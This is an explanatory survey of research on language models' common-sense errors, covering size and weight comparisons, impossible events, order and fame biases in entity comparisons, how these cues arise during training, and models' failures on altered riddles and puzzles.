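The social areas near the top are ones that people often write about, while the two at the bottom concern things they can usually see. Reporting bias would produce this pattern, but it can't be the whole explanation. In one physical-relations template, one object occupies more space than another, and the matching target is that the first object is bigger. The model only needs to know what "bigger" means, not the size of either object.

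Some errors depended on details that shouldn't matter. Ivanova and colleagues made five versions of the test with different names, objects and places, and the score of phi-2, a small model, varied by about 7 percentage points across the versions. Longer items were harder for the models. People made mistakes too, often accepting that a bakery to the north of someone is to the south once that person turns around.

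The method of asking affected scores even more. MPT-7B scored 73% when the researchers compared probabilities, but 2% when they asked it to rate each combination from 1 to 5 and required a higher rating for the right one. This was largely because models like this tended to give the same number every time, so the ratings didn't reflect information that was present in the model's probabilities.

### Unlikely, impossible and inconceivable events

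Two studies from 2025 examine what models have learned about events that rarely appear in text because they are strange or impossible. Hu and colleagues wrote 70 phrases with four possible endings each. For example, a phrase about baking a cake could end with it inside an oven (probable), an air fryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh (inconceivable). They measured the surprisal of each ending, the negative logarithm of its probability given the start of the phrase, averaged over its tokens.

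On average, all five models tested, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, ranked the four kinds of ending in that order. People rated the last two kinds about equally likely, giving impossible events an average of 5 and inconceivable ones 4 on a scale from 0 to 100, although they could tell them apart fairly well when asked to sort them into categories.

Hu and colleagues also tested an existing, simpler predictor that only counts how often sequences of words appear in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. It couldn't separate the four categories, but OLMo, a neural model trained on the same collection, learned to do so. The text therefore contained the information, even though counting exact phrases didn't reveal it. This supports the idea that models can learn facts that nobody states.

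In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found that such knowledge is easy to override. They used 154 sets of English sentences whose endings varied in whether the event was possible and whether the word was related to the topic. For example, in "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...", "doctor" is possible and typical, "guest" is possible but unrelated to the topic, "medication" is impossible but related, and "stamp" is impossible and unrelated.

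Llama 3 8B gave the typical ending a higher probability than the impossible but fitting one in 98% of cases. It also ranked endings like "guest" above endings like "stamp" in 79% of cases, but ranked them above endings like "medication" in only 31%. None of the 35 models did better than chance on this last comparison, and a smaller set of sentences in Mandarin gave the same result. Larger models were no better at it. In Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies from many stages of training, performance never rose above chance at any stage or size.

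The two studies agree that models rank typical events above impossible ones. They differ on unlikely events, probably because of how the researchers chose the words. In the first study, the improbable endings often suit the topic better than the impossible ones. Detergent, for example, has more to do with washing hair than a rainbow does. Hu and colleagues controlled for how common each word was but not for how well it fitted the topic, so some of the separation they found could come from association. Michaelov and colleagues tested cases where association and possibility favored different endings, and found that models usually preferred the associated one.

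Their own test also has limits. All the impossible sentences give a lifeless thing the role of a living one, so the results may not carry over to impossible sizes or weights. They tested only base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The probability of a sentence also differs from a judgement about the event it describes. Hu and colleagues note that "dragon" is a very likely word after "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", although dragons don't exist. A model that gives "medication" a higher probability than "guest" might still answer correctly when asked whether a medication can discover anything.

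### How much missing knowledge explains

Missing knowledge is now an unlikely explanation when a model wrongly compares objects as different as a rock and a ferry. GPT-3 was already within 3 percentage points of people on ordinary size comparisons, so that test could do little to distinguish better models. The evidence on weight is less direct because both weight tests had flaws that could hide what a model had learned. Their low scores therefore don't show that models failed to learn about weight from text, which contains plenty of information about it in descriptions of throwing, carrying and loading.

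The age of the results is another reason not to apply them to current models. The PROST and weight-triplet scores come from models released by 2022, NEWTON's from models up to GPT-4, and EWoK's from models up to Llama 3. The best of those models still scored well below people on the reversed contexts and the spatial questions, so those tests had more room to show differences between later models than ordinary comparisons did.

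Missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation for an error when two objects are close in weight. Many pairs of household appliances differ by less than a factor of two, and knowing that people can lift both doesn't reveal which is heavier. A model would need the weights themselves or a lot of indirect evidence, and for obscure products it may have neither. Even with the weights, models sometimes give the correct value for each object and still choose the wrong one.

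## How fame, order of mention and word association sway a comparison

A model that can state the lengths of two rivers should be able to name the longer one. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models comparison questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and separately asked them for the two lengths. The models' choices often contradicted their own figures. Their choices also depended on which item came first in the question, which was more famous, and which was more closely associated with words like "long".

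### Two ways to ask about the same facts

The researchers took ten kinds of things from Wikidata, a free database, each with one numerical property, such as the height of buildings or the number of students at universities. Most of the sets contain the 1,000 or so entries whose pages get the most views. The researchers split each set at the middle value and paired every entry with one random entry from each half to get a mix of easy and hard pairs.

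Each pair went into 12 prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger of the two things and three for the smaller, and each wording named the pair in both orders. A model that always picked the first name would therefore score exactly 50%. Three more wordings asked for the value of a single thing, such as the length of one river in kilometres, and the researchers kept whichever answer had the lowest perplexity. They then calculated three measures:

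- Pairwise accuracy is the share of direct answers that are right.
- Numerical accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model's own estimates put the two things in the right order.
- Internal consistency is the share of direct answers that agree with the order of the model's own estimates.

A model can answer a comparison correctly and still contradict its own estimates. When asked for each mountain's height separately, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686. The true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres, so its estimates rank the pair wrongly. If it then correctly answers that Mount Davis is lower, its pairwise accuracy rises but its internal consistency falls.

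The models have between 1 and 32 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families. For the main experiment they had to answer briefly, without a chain of thought.

### Estimates that beat the direct answers

Averaged over the ten sets, numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy. The smallest models' direct answers were barely better than guesses. Users of these models would have gotten more comparisons right by asking for the two numbers and comparing them by hand.

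Larger models gave better direct answers, but their numerical estimates weren't always better. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B estimated more accurately than some much larger models but did worse when they had to choose, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their worse choices.

Some details of the method favour the estimates, though. When a reply contained several numbers, the software kept the one closest to the true value, to skip years and alternative units. The researchers also left out cases without a usable number, which for Llama3-8B were 11% on average and 48% on its worst set. If those were mostly things the model knew little about, leaving them out made its knowledge look better. The two questions also differ for cities, since the numerical prompts ask for the population including the metropolitan area and the comparisons ask only which city has more people.

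An earlier experiment found a similar gap with a stricter check on knowledge. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked Llama 3 8B for people's birth years and kept only the people whose year it got right. They then asked it 5,000 yes-or-no questions about who was born first. The model could have scored 100% by comparing the years it had already given, but it scored 75.6% with the best of ten wordings and 50.0% with the worst.

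### Measuring the three surface cues

Lehmann and colleagues looked for what determined the answers instead. Order of mention is the easiest surface cue to measure, because the two versions of a question differ only in which name comes first. It had also been consistent with all of GPT-3's answers to Kevin Lacker's questions about weight.

The study measured fame, which it calls popularity, using a ranking of Wikidata entries by page views. A model that relied on this cue would name the more famous of two rivers as the longer one.

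Word association is harder to measure, because it takes some record of which words keep company in text. The researchers used a ready-made collection of word vectors, called Numberbatch, in which words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists of numbers. For each property they chose five adjectives for high values and five for low ones. For rivers, the high ones were "longest", "largest", "broadest", "deep" and "big", and the low ones were "shortest", "smallest", "shallow", "narrow" and "tiny". They averaged each group to get two vectors, v⁺ and v⁻, and scored a thing with vector e by

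score(e) = cos(e, v⁺ − v⁻)

The difference v⁺ − v⁻ points from the "small" words towards the "large" ones. The cosine measures how closely e points the same way, from −1 for the opposite direction to 1 for the same. The cue favours the thing with the higher score.

The study didn't include rocks or ferries, but comparing their weights illustrates the word-association cue. The cue scores each noun against the average vector of words such as "heavy", "heaviest" and "massive", minus the average of words such as "light", "lightest" and "tiny". Writers often use "heavy" near "rock" and seldom near "ferry", so "rock" would probably score higher and the cue would favour the wrong answer. Part of that score might come from articles about heavy rock music. The fame cue might also favour the rock, since "rock" is the more common word.

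In the study's own data, the jalapeño has a closer association with words like "hottest" than Pepper X does, although Pepper X is about 150 times hotter on the Scoville scale. The Red Fort in Delhi, at 33 metres, beats the 266-metre Colonius tower in Cologne on words like "tallest". More often than not, however, both cues point to the right answer:

| Things | Property | Number of entries | Pairs where the more famous is larger | Pairs where association favours the larger |
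|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical elements | Atomic number | 118 | 24% | 50% |
| Buildings | Height | 1,000 | 50% | 55% |
| Cities | Population | 1,000 | 63% | 61% |
| Countries | Population | 196 | 68% | 68% |
| Mountains | Elevation | 997 | 56% | 52% |
| People | Social media followers | 999 | 58% | 52% |
| Peppers | Scoville heat units | 45 | 61% | 58% |
| Rivers | Length | 999 | 61% | 54% |
| Stadiums | Capacity | 999 | 65% | 51% |
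| Universities | Enrolled students | 1,000 | 61% | 55% |

The chemical elements are the exception for fame, because well-known ones such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are light.

### Separating the cues from knowledge and from each other

When a model names Mount Everest as the higher mountain, the answer doesn't show whether the model used the mountain's height, its fame or its association with the word "highest". To separate these, the researchers labelled every case with four yes-or-no features: whether the larger thing is the more famous one, whether the question names it first, whether word association favours it, and whether the model's own estimates rank the pair correctly. This gives 16 combinations. For each wording, they counted the cases in the rarest combination and drew that many at random from each of the others.

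For example, if the rarest combination has 40 cases, the balanced subset has 16 × 40 = 640 cases. The larger thing is the more famous one in half of them (320). Both halves contain the same mix of the other three features, so order, association and the model's estimates can't explain a difference in accuracy between the halves.

The measure of a cue's effect is the risk ratio, which is the accuracy when the cue favours the right answer divided by the accuracy when it favours the wrong one:

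RR = P(correct | cue favours the right answer) / P(correct | cue favours the wrong answer)

Suppose the model is right in 192 of the 320 cases (60%) where the larger thing is more famous, and in 160 of the other 320 (50%). The risk ratio is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that fame made no difference.

The same gain in percentage points gives a smaller ratio when the starting accuracy is higher. Going from 50% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.2, but going from 80% to 90% gives 1.125. Lehmann and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the ratios of different models.

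Balancing also discards a lot of data. For countries, it left eight of the ten models with fewer than 100 of their roughly 4,700 answers. One answer for each of the 16 combinations in each of the six wordings would make 96, so a total of 90 or 77 means that some combinations had no cases. Larger sets, such as cities, still had thousands of answers for every model.

### Order is the strongest cue and association the weakest

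Order of mention had the largest effect of the three surface cues in every model, with a risk ratio (RR) of almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. If a model is right 55% of the time on a balanced subset, a ratio of 2 means 73% accuracy when the larger thing is in the favoured position and 37% when it isn't. Some models favour the first position and others the second, so the researchers reported the greater of RR and 1/RR.

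Risk ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and only about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. At 60% overall accuracy, these are gaps of roughly 6 to 13 percentage points for fame and 3 to 8 for word association. Both effects appeared in models of every size.

The fourth feature, whether the model's own numerical estimates were right, reached a ratio of about 1.5 in the largest models. In most of the small and mid-sized models, it affected the answer less than the order of the two names did.

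The evidence for an effect of order is also stronger than the evidence for the other two. An experimenter can swap two names without changing anything else, but can't change how famous the Mystic River is. Things that differ in fame also differ in other ways, and the balanced subset only controls for the features that the researchers measured. They estimated that an unmeasured factor could explain away the effect of order in Qwen3-1.7B only if it were associated with both the cue and correct answers by a risk ratio of at least 3.28 each. Ratios of about 1.1 to 1.6 would be enough to explain away the effects of fame and association.

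Word association ranks last among the three influences, although it is the first explanation that comes to mind when a model says that a rock is heavier than a ferry. Before blaming the association between "rock" and "heavy", it helps to swap the two words in the question. If the answer changes to "ferry", it depended on the order of mention.

The study may understate the effect of association, however. Numberbatch only approximates how often words occur together in the models' training text, which the researchers didn't count, and an imprecise measure usually makes an effect look smaller. The feature also records only which thing has the higher score, so a pair with nearly equal scores counts as much as a pair in which only one thing has a strong association. Few people associate the Bega River with "short", whereas common nouns such as "rock" and "feather" have strong associations. In the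 sentences of Michaelov and colleagues, which used common nouns, association usually outweighed possibility.

Most models were also more accurate when asked to name the larger thing than the smaller one, though the difference was negligible for Qwen3-32B.

### Predicting a model's choice without the facts

If surface cues decide many of a model's answers, those cues alone should be enough to predict them. To test this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of a choice. Its features were which thing was more famous and which had the higher association score, and a constant term captured any preference for the first or second position. It did not include lengths, heights or populations. They fitted it separately for each model, wording and property, and tested it on pairs that were not used in the fitting.

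For the smallest models, this formula predicted the choices better than the models' own numerical estimates. But it predicted only 59% of Llama3-1B's choices and 60% of OLMo2-1B's, when a coin toss would get 50%, and much of those two models' behavior looks like noise. The cues predicted more of the choices made by Qwen3-1.7B (69%) and OLMo2-7B (70%).

For the 24B and 32B models, the formula still predicted 64% or 65% of the answers, although at those sizes the models' own estimates predicted them better. Cues may have decided fewer answers than that, because the regression used all the pairs, including the many in which the more famous thing really is larger. In those pairs, the formula can correctly predict an answer that the model reached from the facts.

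When the cues and a model's estimates pointed to different answers, small models more often followed the cues, and large models more often followed the estimates. Answers that followed the estimates were mostly right, and those that followed the cues were mostly wrong. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B often followed the cues against their estimates, a relevance failure that explains why their direct answers were poor even though their estimates were good.

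When the cues and the estimates agreed, the researchers swapped the names and asked again. Small and mid-sized models often switched answers, as the formula predicted. But almost all models kept the same answer in about 30% of these cases, even though the formula now predicted the other one.

### When larger models follow their numbers

Lehmann and colleagues then compared the answers that followed the estimates with those that followed the cues. They expressed each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by their typical standard deviation.

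In the 32B models, the two estimates were much further apart when the answer agreed with them than when it didn't (d of about 0.79). The 1B models showed almost no difference (d of about 0.04), so a wider gap didn't make them more likely to use their estimates. The large models also relied more on the cues when their estimates were less accurate or varied more between the three wordings.

The researchers conclude that larger models choose between two strategies, and suggest that this is a kind of "meta-cognitive capability", but a model could produce the same pattern by always adding the same two influences. For example, if being named first adds 1 to the log-odds that the model picks an item, and each factor of ten between the estimates adds 2 for the larger item, then the estimates for two rivers that differ by 20% contribute only about 0.16, and the order determines the answer. If one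 river is ten times longer, the estimates contribute 2, which outweighs the order. A larger model might simply give the estimates more weight. With these made-up numbers, the estimates would add about 11 for a ferry 400,000 times heavier than a rock, far more than any of the cues could offset.

A model's estimates can vary, so some answers that seem to ignore them may instead follow an estimate that the researchers did not record. For example, if a model gives three different lengths for a river, its direct answer may be based on a length other than the recorded one.

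Deciding between these accounts would take a look inside the models, which the study didn't attempt. El-Shangiti and colleagues did look inside three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the lists of numbers that a model computes for a person's name, they found a direction that tracks the birth year. They then shifted the second person's numbers along it:

h ← h + αv/‖v‖

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer, v is the direction and α sets the size of the shift. Shifting h along v changed the yes-or-no answer more often than shifting it in a random direction, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. So even small models seem to use stored years when they compare people. The test counted every changed answer, including changes in the wrong direction, so it doesn't show that the models compare the years correctly. For the latitudes of places, where Llama 3 8B's direct answers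 were close to chance, the shift had little more effect than a random one.

These later models have numerical knowledge and use it some of the time. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learned only correlations between words, which would be too strong a claim about the later models.

### Writing out the reasoning first

Lehmann and colleagues also let the three Qwen3 models write a chain of thought of up to 1,024 tokens before answering. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost the same amount. The effects of order, fame and association became negligible in the 8B and 32B models, but order still strongly affected the 1.7B model's answers.

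Internal consistency stayed well below 100%, so the researchers read a sample of the model's written reasoning. In many cases the model seemed to pick an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. Sometimes it skipped the reasoning, gave reasons that weren't numerical, or ran out of tokens. The researchers don't report how often each happened, and reasoning that appears to justify an earlier choice doesn't prove there was one.

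Some of the remaining inconsistency is harmless. Qwen3-32B wrote that Mount Davis and Grand Colombier were about 1,482 and 1,547 metres high and correctly chose Mount Davis as the lower one. The answer agrees with the heights in its reasoning, but it counts as inconsistent because the model had given different heights when asked about each mountain separately. In the study's two other examples, about peppers and rivers, the chain of thought also contains more accurate numbers than the model's direct answers, and the correct answer counts as inconsistent. The measure therefore underestimates how often a model using a chain of thought follows the numbers it has written.

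### How the cues arise during training

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed models through training to see when they pick up these habits. At each point, they tested whether the models' choices were best predicted by how often the training text had mentioned each option, the order of mention, or the true values. Frequency was the best predictor at first, then order, and the true values only later, if at all.

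One example is whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears 211.5 million times in OLMo 2's training text and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil has about 15 times the area. A model that relies on frequency gets this wrong, but across 215 countries and territories, the logarithms of frequency and area have a correlation of 0.62. Choosing the more frequent name is therefore a decent rule for a model that hasn't yet learned the areas.

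Chan's team also changed the training text, which gives better evidence about causes than comparing famous and obscure things. They trained small models of 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus some sentences that correctly compare two countries. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the text or less, the models never got past relying on order of mention. At 0.1% they went through all three phases, and at 1% they skipped the order phase. In another version, the team selected texts so that all countries came up about equally often. The early reliance on frequency was then much weaker, and the models learned the comparison faster. This selection also changes the topics of the text, so frequency may not be the only cause.

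The OLMo 2 models, trained on natural text alone, went through the same sequence of phases. When asked about countries' areas, the 1B and 7B models never moved beyond relying on order of mention. The 13B model began to follow the true values after about 1 trillion training tokens, and the 32B model after about 400 billion. This fits the results of Lehmann and colleagues, who tested chatbot versions of the 1B, 7B and 32B models and found that order of mention had an especially strong effect on the 7B model.

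Even the 32B model had learned some comparisons better than others by the end of this training. When comparing countries by area, it chose correctly in both orders for 78% of pairs, and its choice changed with the order for 13%. When comparing universities by number of students, those figures were 53% and 38%, and when the order did change its choice, it nearly always favoured the first name. In the small models, a weaker preference for frequently mentioned names also lasted into late training, similar to the modest effect of fame in finished models.

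### Errors that the cues don't explain

Controlling for order and wording doesn't make models fully consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models with up to 35 billion parameters on comparisons of 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. The models compared every pair several times, in four wordings and both orders, with random labels for the options.

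Suppose a model compares two stored values with some random error. If it picks city A over city B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time, since A is further ahead of C than B is. The models broke this rule more than random error could explain, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

Many of the violations involved particular cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices looked like a mixture of several rankings. Two of these rankings put Denver third in population, almost level with New York, while the most common one put it 41st out of 50. Denver is the 19th-largest US city. Neither order of mention nor a fixed level of fame can explain why its rank varies. *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, by Wolfram and Schein, reports a related pattern in GPT-4o. The model made the same mistakes however a question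 was phrased, and in whatever language, but it often gave incompatible answers to very different questions that relied on the same information.

### Larger models

The comparison study tested no models larger than 32 billion parameters, so it leaves out the ones most people use. Later evidence suggests that order matters less in those. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the performance of the two largest models it tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2, varied much less than that of smaller ones when the right option changed position in multiple-choice tests. GPT-5.2 still showed the effect, and adding "Let's think step by step" reduced it in almost all models.

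Larger models can still fail to use facts they have. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist and offer two names. Most of the description fits both people, but one fact rules out one of them. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately, once for each scientist.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Both facts right when asked separately | Wrong choices among those |
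|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% |
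| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little thinking chose the wrong scientist in almost a fifth of the cases where it had both facts. Gemini's low error rates call for some caution because the researchers used Gemini to write the questions. When they put both scientists' profiles into the prompt, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time, so the difficulty lay in recalling the right fact while choosing.

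All of these models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. With high thinking, GPT-5.2 was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% in the others. This is compatible with the smaller models' preference for famous rivers and cities. A model knows more about famous people, so it can more easily notice that a description can't fit them, and this could hide a mild preference for their names.

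Rivers, cities and scientists also differ from everyday objects because they have published figures that a model can recall, as a particular building has a published height. "A rock" has no single weight, so a model has to settle on a typical one before comparing. None of these studies tested that step. Their pairs also include many near-ties, whereas a rock and a ferry differ greatly in weight, so order and fame probably have smaller effects on such an easy question than the averages here.

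Hu, Tong and colleagues suspect that the errors come from links between a name and a particular fact. In their example, a model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein fits the description of a physicist who did *not* formulate the theory of special relativity. The description rules out Einstein, but text about special relativity mentions him so often that a model may choose him anyway.

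## Errors on familiar riddles with one fact changed

If someone changes a fact in a famous riddle so that the usual answer becomes wrong, a model may give the usual answer anyway, because people repeat the riddle and its answer together, almost word for word. This is a relevance failure like the one Einstein's name causes, except that the surface cue is the wording of the whole question.

### A pound of feathers

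An old riddle asks which weighs more, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. People who answer "lead" are thinking of the material and overlooking the equal weights. GPT-3 made the same mistake in *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (Willig, Zečević and colleagues, 2022). Asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, it chose the metal. When the researchers then wrote that most people say the metal is heavier and added "but in reality?", it answered, "They weigh the same."

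However, the new wording, "But in reality?", usually introduces a correction, so GPT-3 could have contradicted the statement without comparing the weights. One could check this by adding the same words to a true statement, such as "Two kilograms of metal are heavier than one kilogram of feathers."

Later models could answer the original riddle but made a different mistake, giving the same answer even when a fact in the question had changed. For example, a model might say that one pound of bricks and two pounds of feathers weigh the same, even though the question states both weights and answering it requires no knowledge of bricks or feathers.

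A chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, made this error with the numbers reversed. In the transcript *Which weighs more, one pound of feathers or two pounds of bricks?*, it replied that both weigh one pound and called this a classic trick question. The error could come from the familiar riddle, in which the weights are equal, but not from associating bricks with heaviness, which would have led to the right answer.

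Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, asked ChatGPT to compare a kilogram of feathers with a pound of lead. It replied that they weigh the same, about 1 kilogram, and then contradicted that answer by correctly stating that a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds.

Roitblat searched Google for different wordings of the riddle. The two usual versions, with a pound on each side, had 4,750 and 1,240 results. The version with a kilogram of feathers and a pound of lead had one result, which dated from after ChatGPT's training. Search counts are a rough guide to what was in the training text, but this gap is large enough to support his conclusion that the similarity to the usual wording produced the error.

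### Likely answers and unlikely ones

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, attribute such errors to language models' training. Since that training consists mostly of predicting the next word of internet text, they expected accuracy to depend on how common the task is, how likely the text of the question is, and how likely the text of the right answer is, even when a fixed procedure gives the answer and probability should be irrelevant.

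Researchers gave five models (Claude 3, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) 11 tasks. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "dog" becomes "qbt". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences and only 13% of those that were unlikely ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

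The frequency of the task and the likelihood of the question also affected accuracy. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the most common form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% into a rare form. It correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences in a cipher and 11% of unlikely ones, although the likelihood of the question generally mattered less than that of the answer.

An altered riddle closely resembles a common question, and the original riddle's answer is a more likely continuation than the right one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the familiar wording adds 4 to the log-odds of "they weigh the same" over the right answer, and the stated weights subtract 3. The total is 1, which gives the wrong answer a probability of 73%. Without the familiar wording, the log-odds would be −3 and the right answer would have a probability of 95%. The model would be using the stated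 weights in both cases.

McCoy and colleagues claim that models are less accurate on unlikely cases, not that they can't solve them. Their figures are also out of date. In a 2024 follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The difference between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared, but it came back when the researchers made the sorting and cipher tasks harder. The model also tended to write more reasoning when the right answer was unlikely.

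### Needless trips across a river

In another old puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of the three. The wolf will eat the goat, and the goat will eat the cabbage, if he leaves them alone together. He needs seven crossings, including one to bring the goat back.

In 2024 people began giving models versions of the river crossing puzzle that need no planning. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes one in which a farmer has two chickens and a boat that holds one person and two animals. The smallest number of crossings is one, but some models answered five. When told in another version that the farmer didn't need to cross at all, GPT-4o still proposed nine crossings.

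Some of these answers are worse than others. A plan with unnecessary trips still works if the question asks only how a man and his sheep can get across, but "five" is wrong if the question asks for the minimum number of crossings.

### Two collections of altered puzzles

*Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub, collects dozens of altered riddles and thought experiments, many of them from other users. In one, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people who are already dead, and the reader can divert it towards a living person. In another, a dead cat is put into Schrödinger's box, and the question is how likely it is to be alive a day later. The collection also has several river crossings, including one with a man, a sheep and a boat with room for both. Models' answers to it included unnecessary trips back and forth, and some mentioned a risk that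 the man might eat the sheep.

The collection has two altered weight riddles, one comparing a kilogram of steel with a single feather and the other a kilogram of feathers with a pound of steel. By version 0.3, from January 2025, cpldcpu noted that large models seemed able to solve the second riddle but many smaller ones still got it wrong. Performance had improved across the collection, especially with OpenAI's o1 models, whose internal reasoning lets them correct mistakes. A user later reran the test with rewritten code. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 30.3% and the newer DeepSeek V3.2 scored 50.1% without reasoning.

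Some of the puzzles are hard for people too. In one well-known puzzle, four people who take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross a bridge share one torch, and at most two can cross at once. They can all get across in 17 minutes. *Misguided Attention* changes the 2 to a 3 and still asks how they can do it in 17 minutes, but the fastest possible time is now 20. Someone who knows the original could easily miss this, so a wrong answer is not much of a failure of common sense.

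Williams and Huckle (2024), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, wrote a test of 30 questions, 12 of them puzzles that mostly alter or simplify familiar ones. The rest are about spatial relations, counting, language, relationships between people or things, and popular science. They graded the answers by hand, with partial credit. The 14 people who took the test averaged 86%, and the best model got 38%:

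| Model | Score | Score after clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30% | 32% |
| Mistral Large | 28% | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 47% |
| Mistral 8x22B | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16% | 17% |

The gap between people and models partly results from how Williams and Huckle chose the questions. They kept a question only if at least one of the models got it wrong, so the scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. They also asked GPT-4 Turbo to suggest puzzles that it might get wrong by sticking to the original version. The ranking is also uncertain, because GPT-4 Turbo's 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 55%.

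One question is to pick the heaviest of three pounds of air, two pounds of bricks, a pound of water and a pound of feathers. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bricks. This is closer to GPT-3's earlier error of choosing the heavy material than to the original riddle's answer, so not every wrong answer to an altered riddle comes from the original solution.

### The same logic in unfamiliar words

A wrong answer to an altered puzzle could also mean that the model can't solve the new problem. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* with 97 "unpuzzles", well-known puzzles that they edited slightly to make the answer obvious.

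One of the original riddles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting changes the difference between any two colour counts by 0 or 3. For one colour to remain, the other two counts must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

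The edited version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and every pair turns maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it used the argument about multiples of 3 from the original solution and never described the simple pairing. Grading only final answers would miss that the original solution influenced the response.

On the full set, o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, got 87.6% of the original puzzles right and 74.2% of the edited versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%, and GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. Of o1's 97 answers to the edited puzzles, 22 were wrong and came with a solution almost identical to the one for the original puzzle.

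For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also made a version with the same logic in a different setting. The chameleons became fans of three football clubs, who switch to the third club whenever two rival fans meet. All nine models did better on these than on the versions that still looked like the famous puzzles:

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
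| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |

The familiar wording therefore lowered the models' accuracy by between 5 and 19 percentage points. It can't be the only cause of the errors, because even o3 got a fifth of the reworded puzzles wrong. Models also fail on questions that aren't based on a famous riddle, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

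### Riddles without the trick

Newer models still make these errors when they answer without reasoning first. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 riddles from the internet and edited out the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, so the days make sense without the horse's name.

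Nine models were given each riddle ten times, with thinking modes off, and asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the edited versions. People scored higher on the edited versions, with 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals. Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the edited riddles.

Accuracy fell much more for some models than for others. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8% of the original riddles correctly but only 30.1% of the edited versions, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 43.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%.

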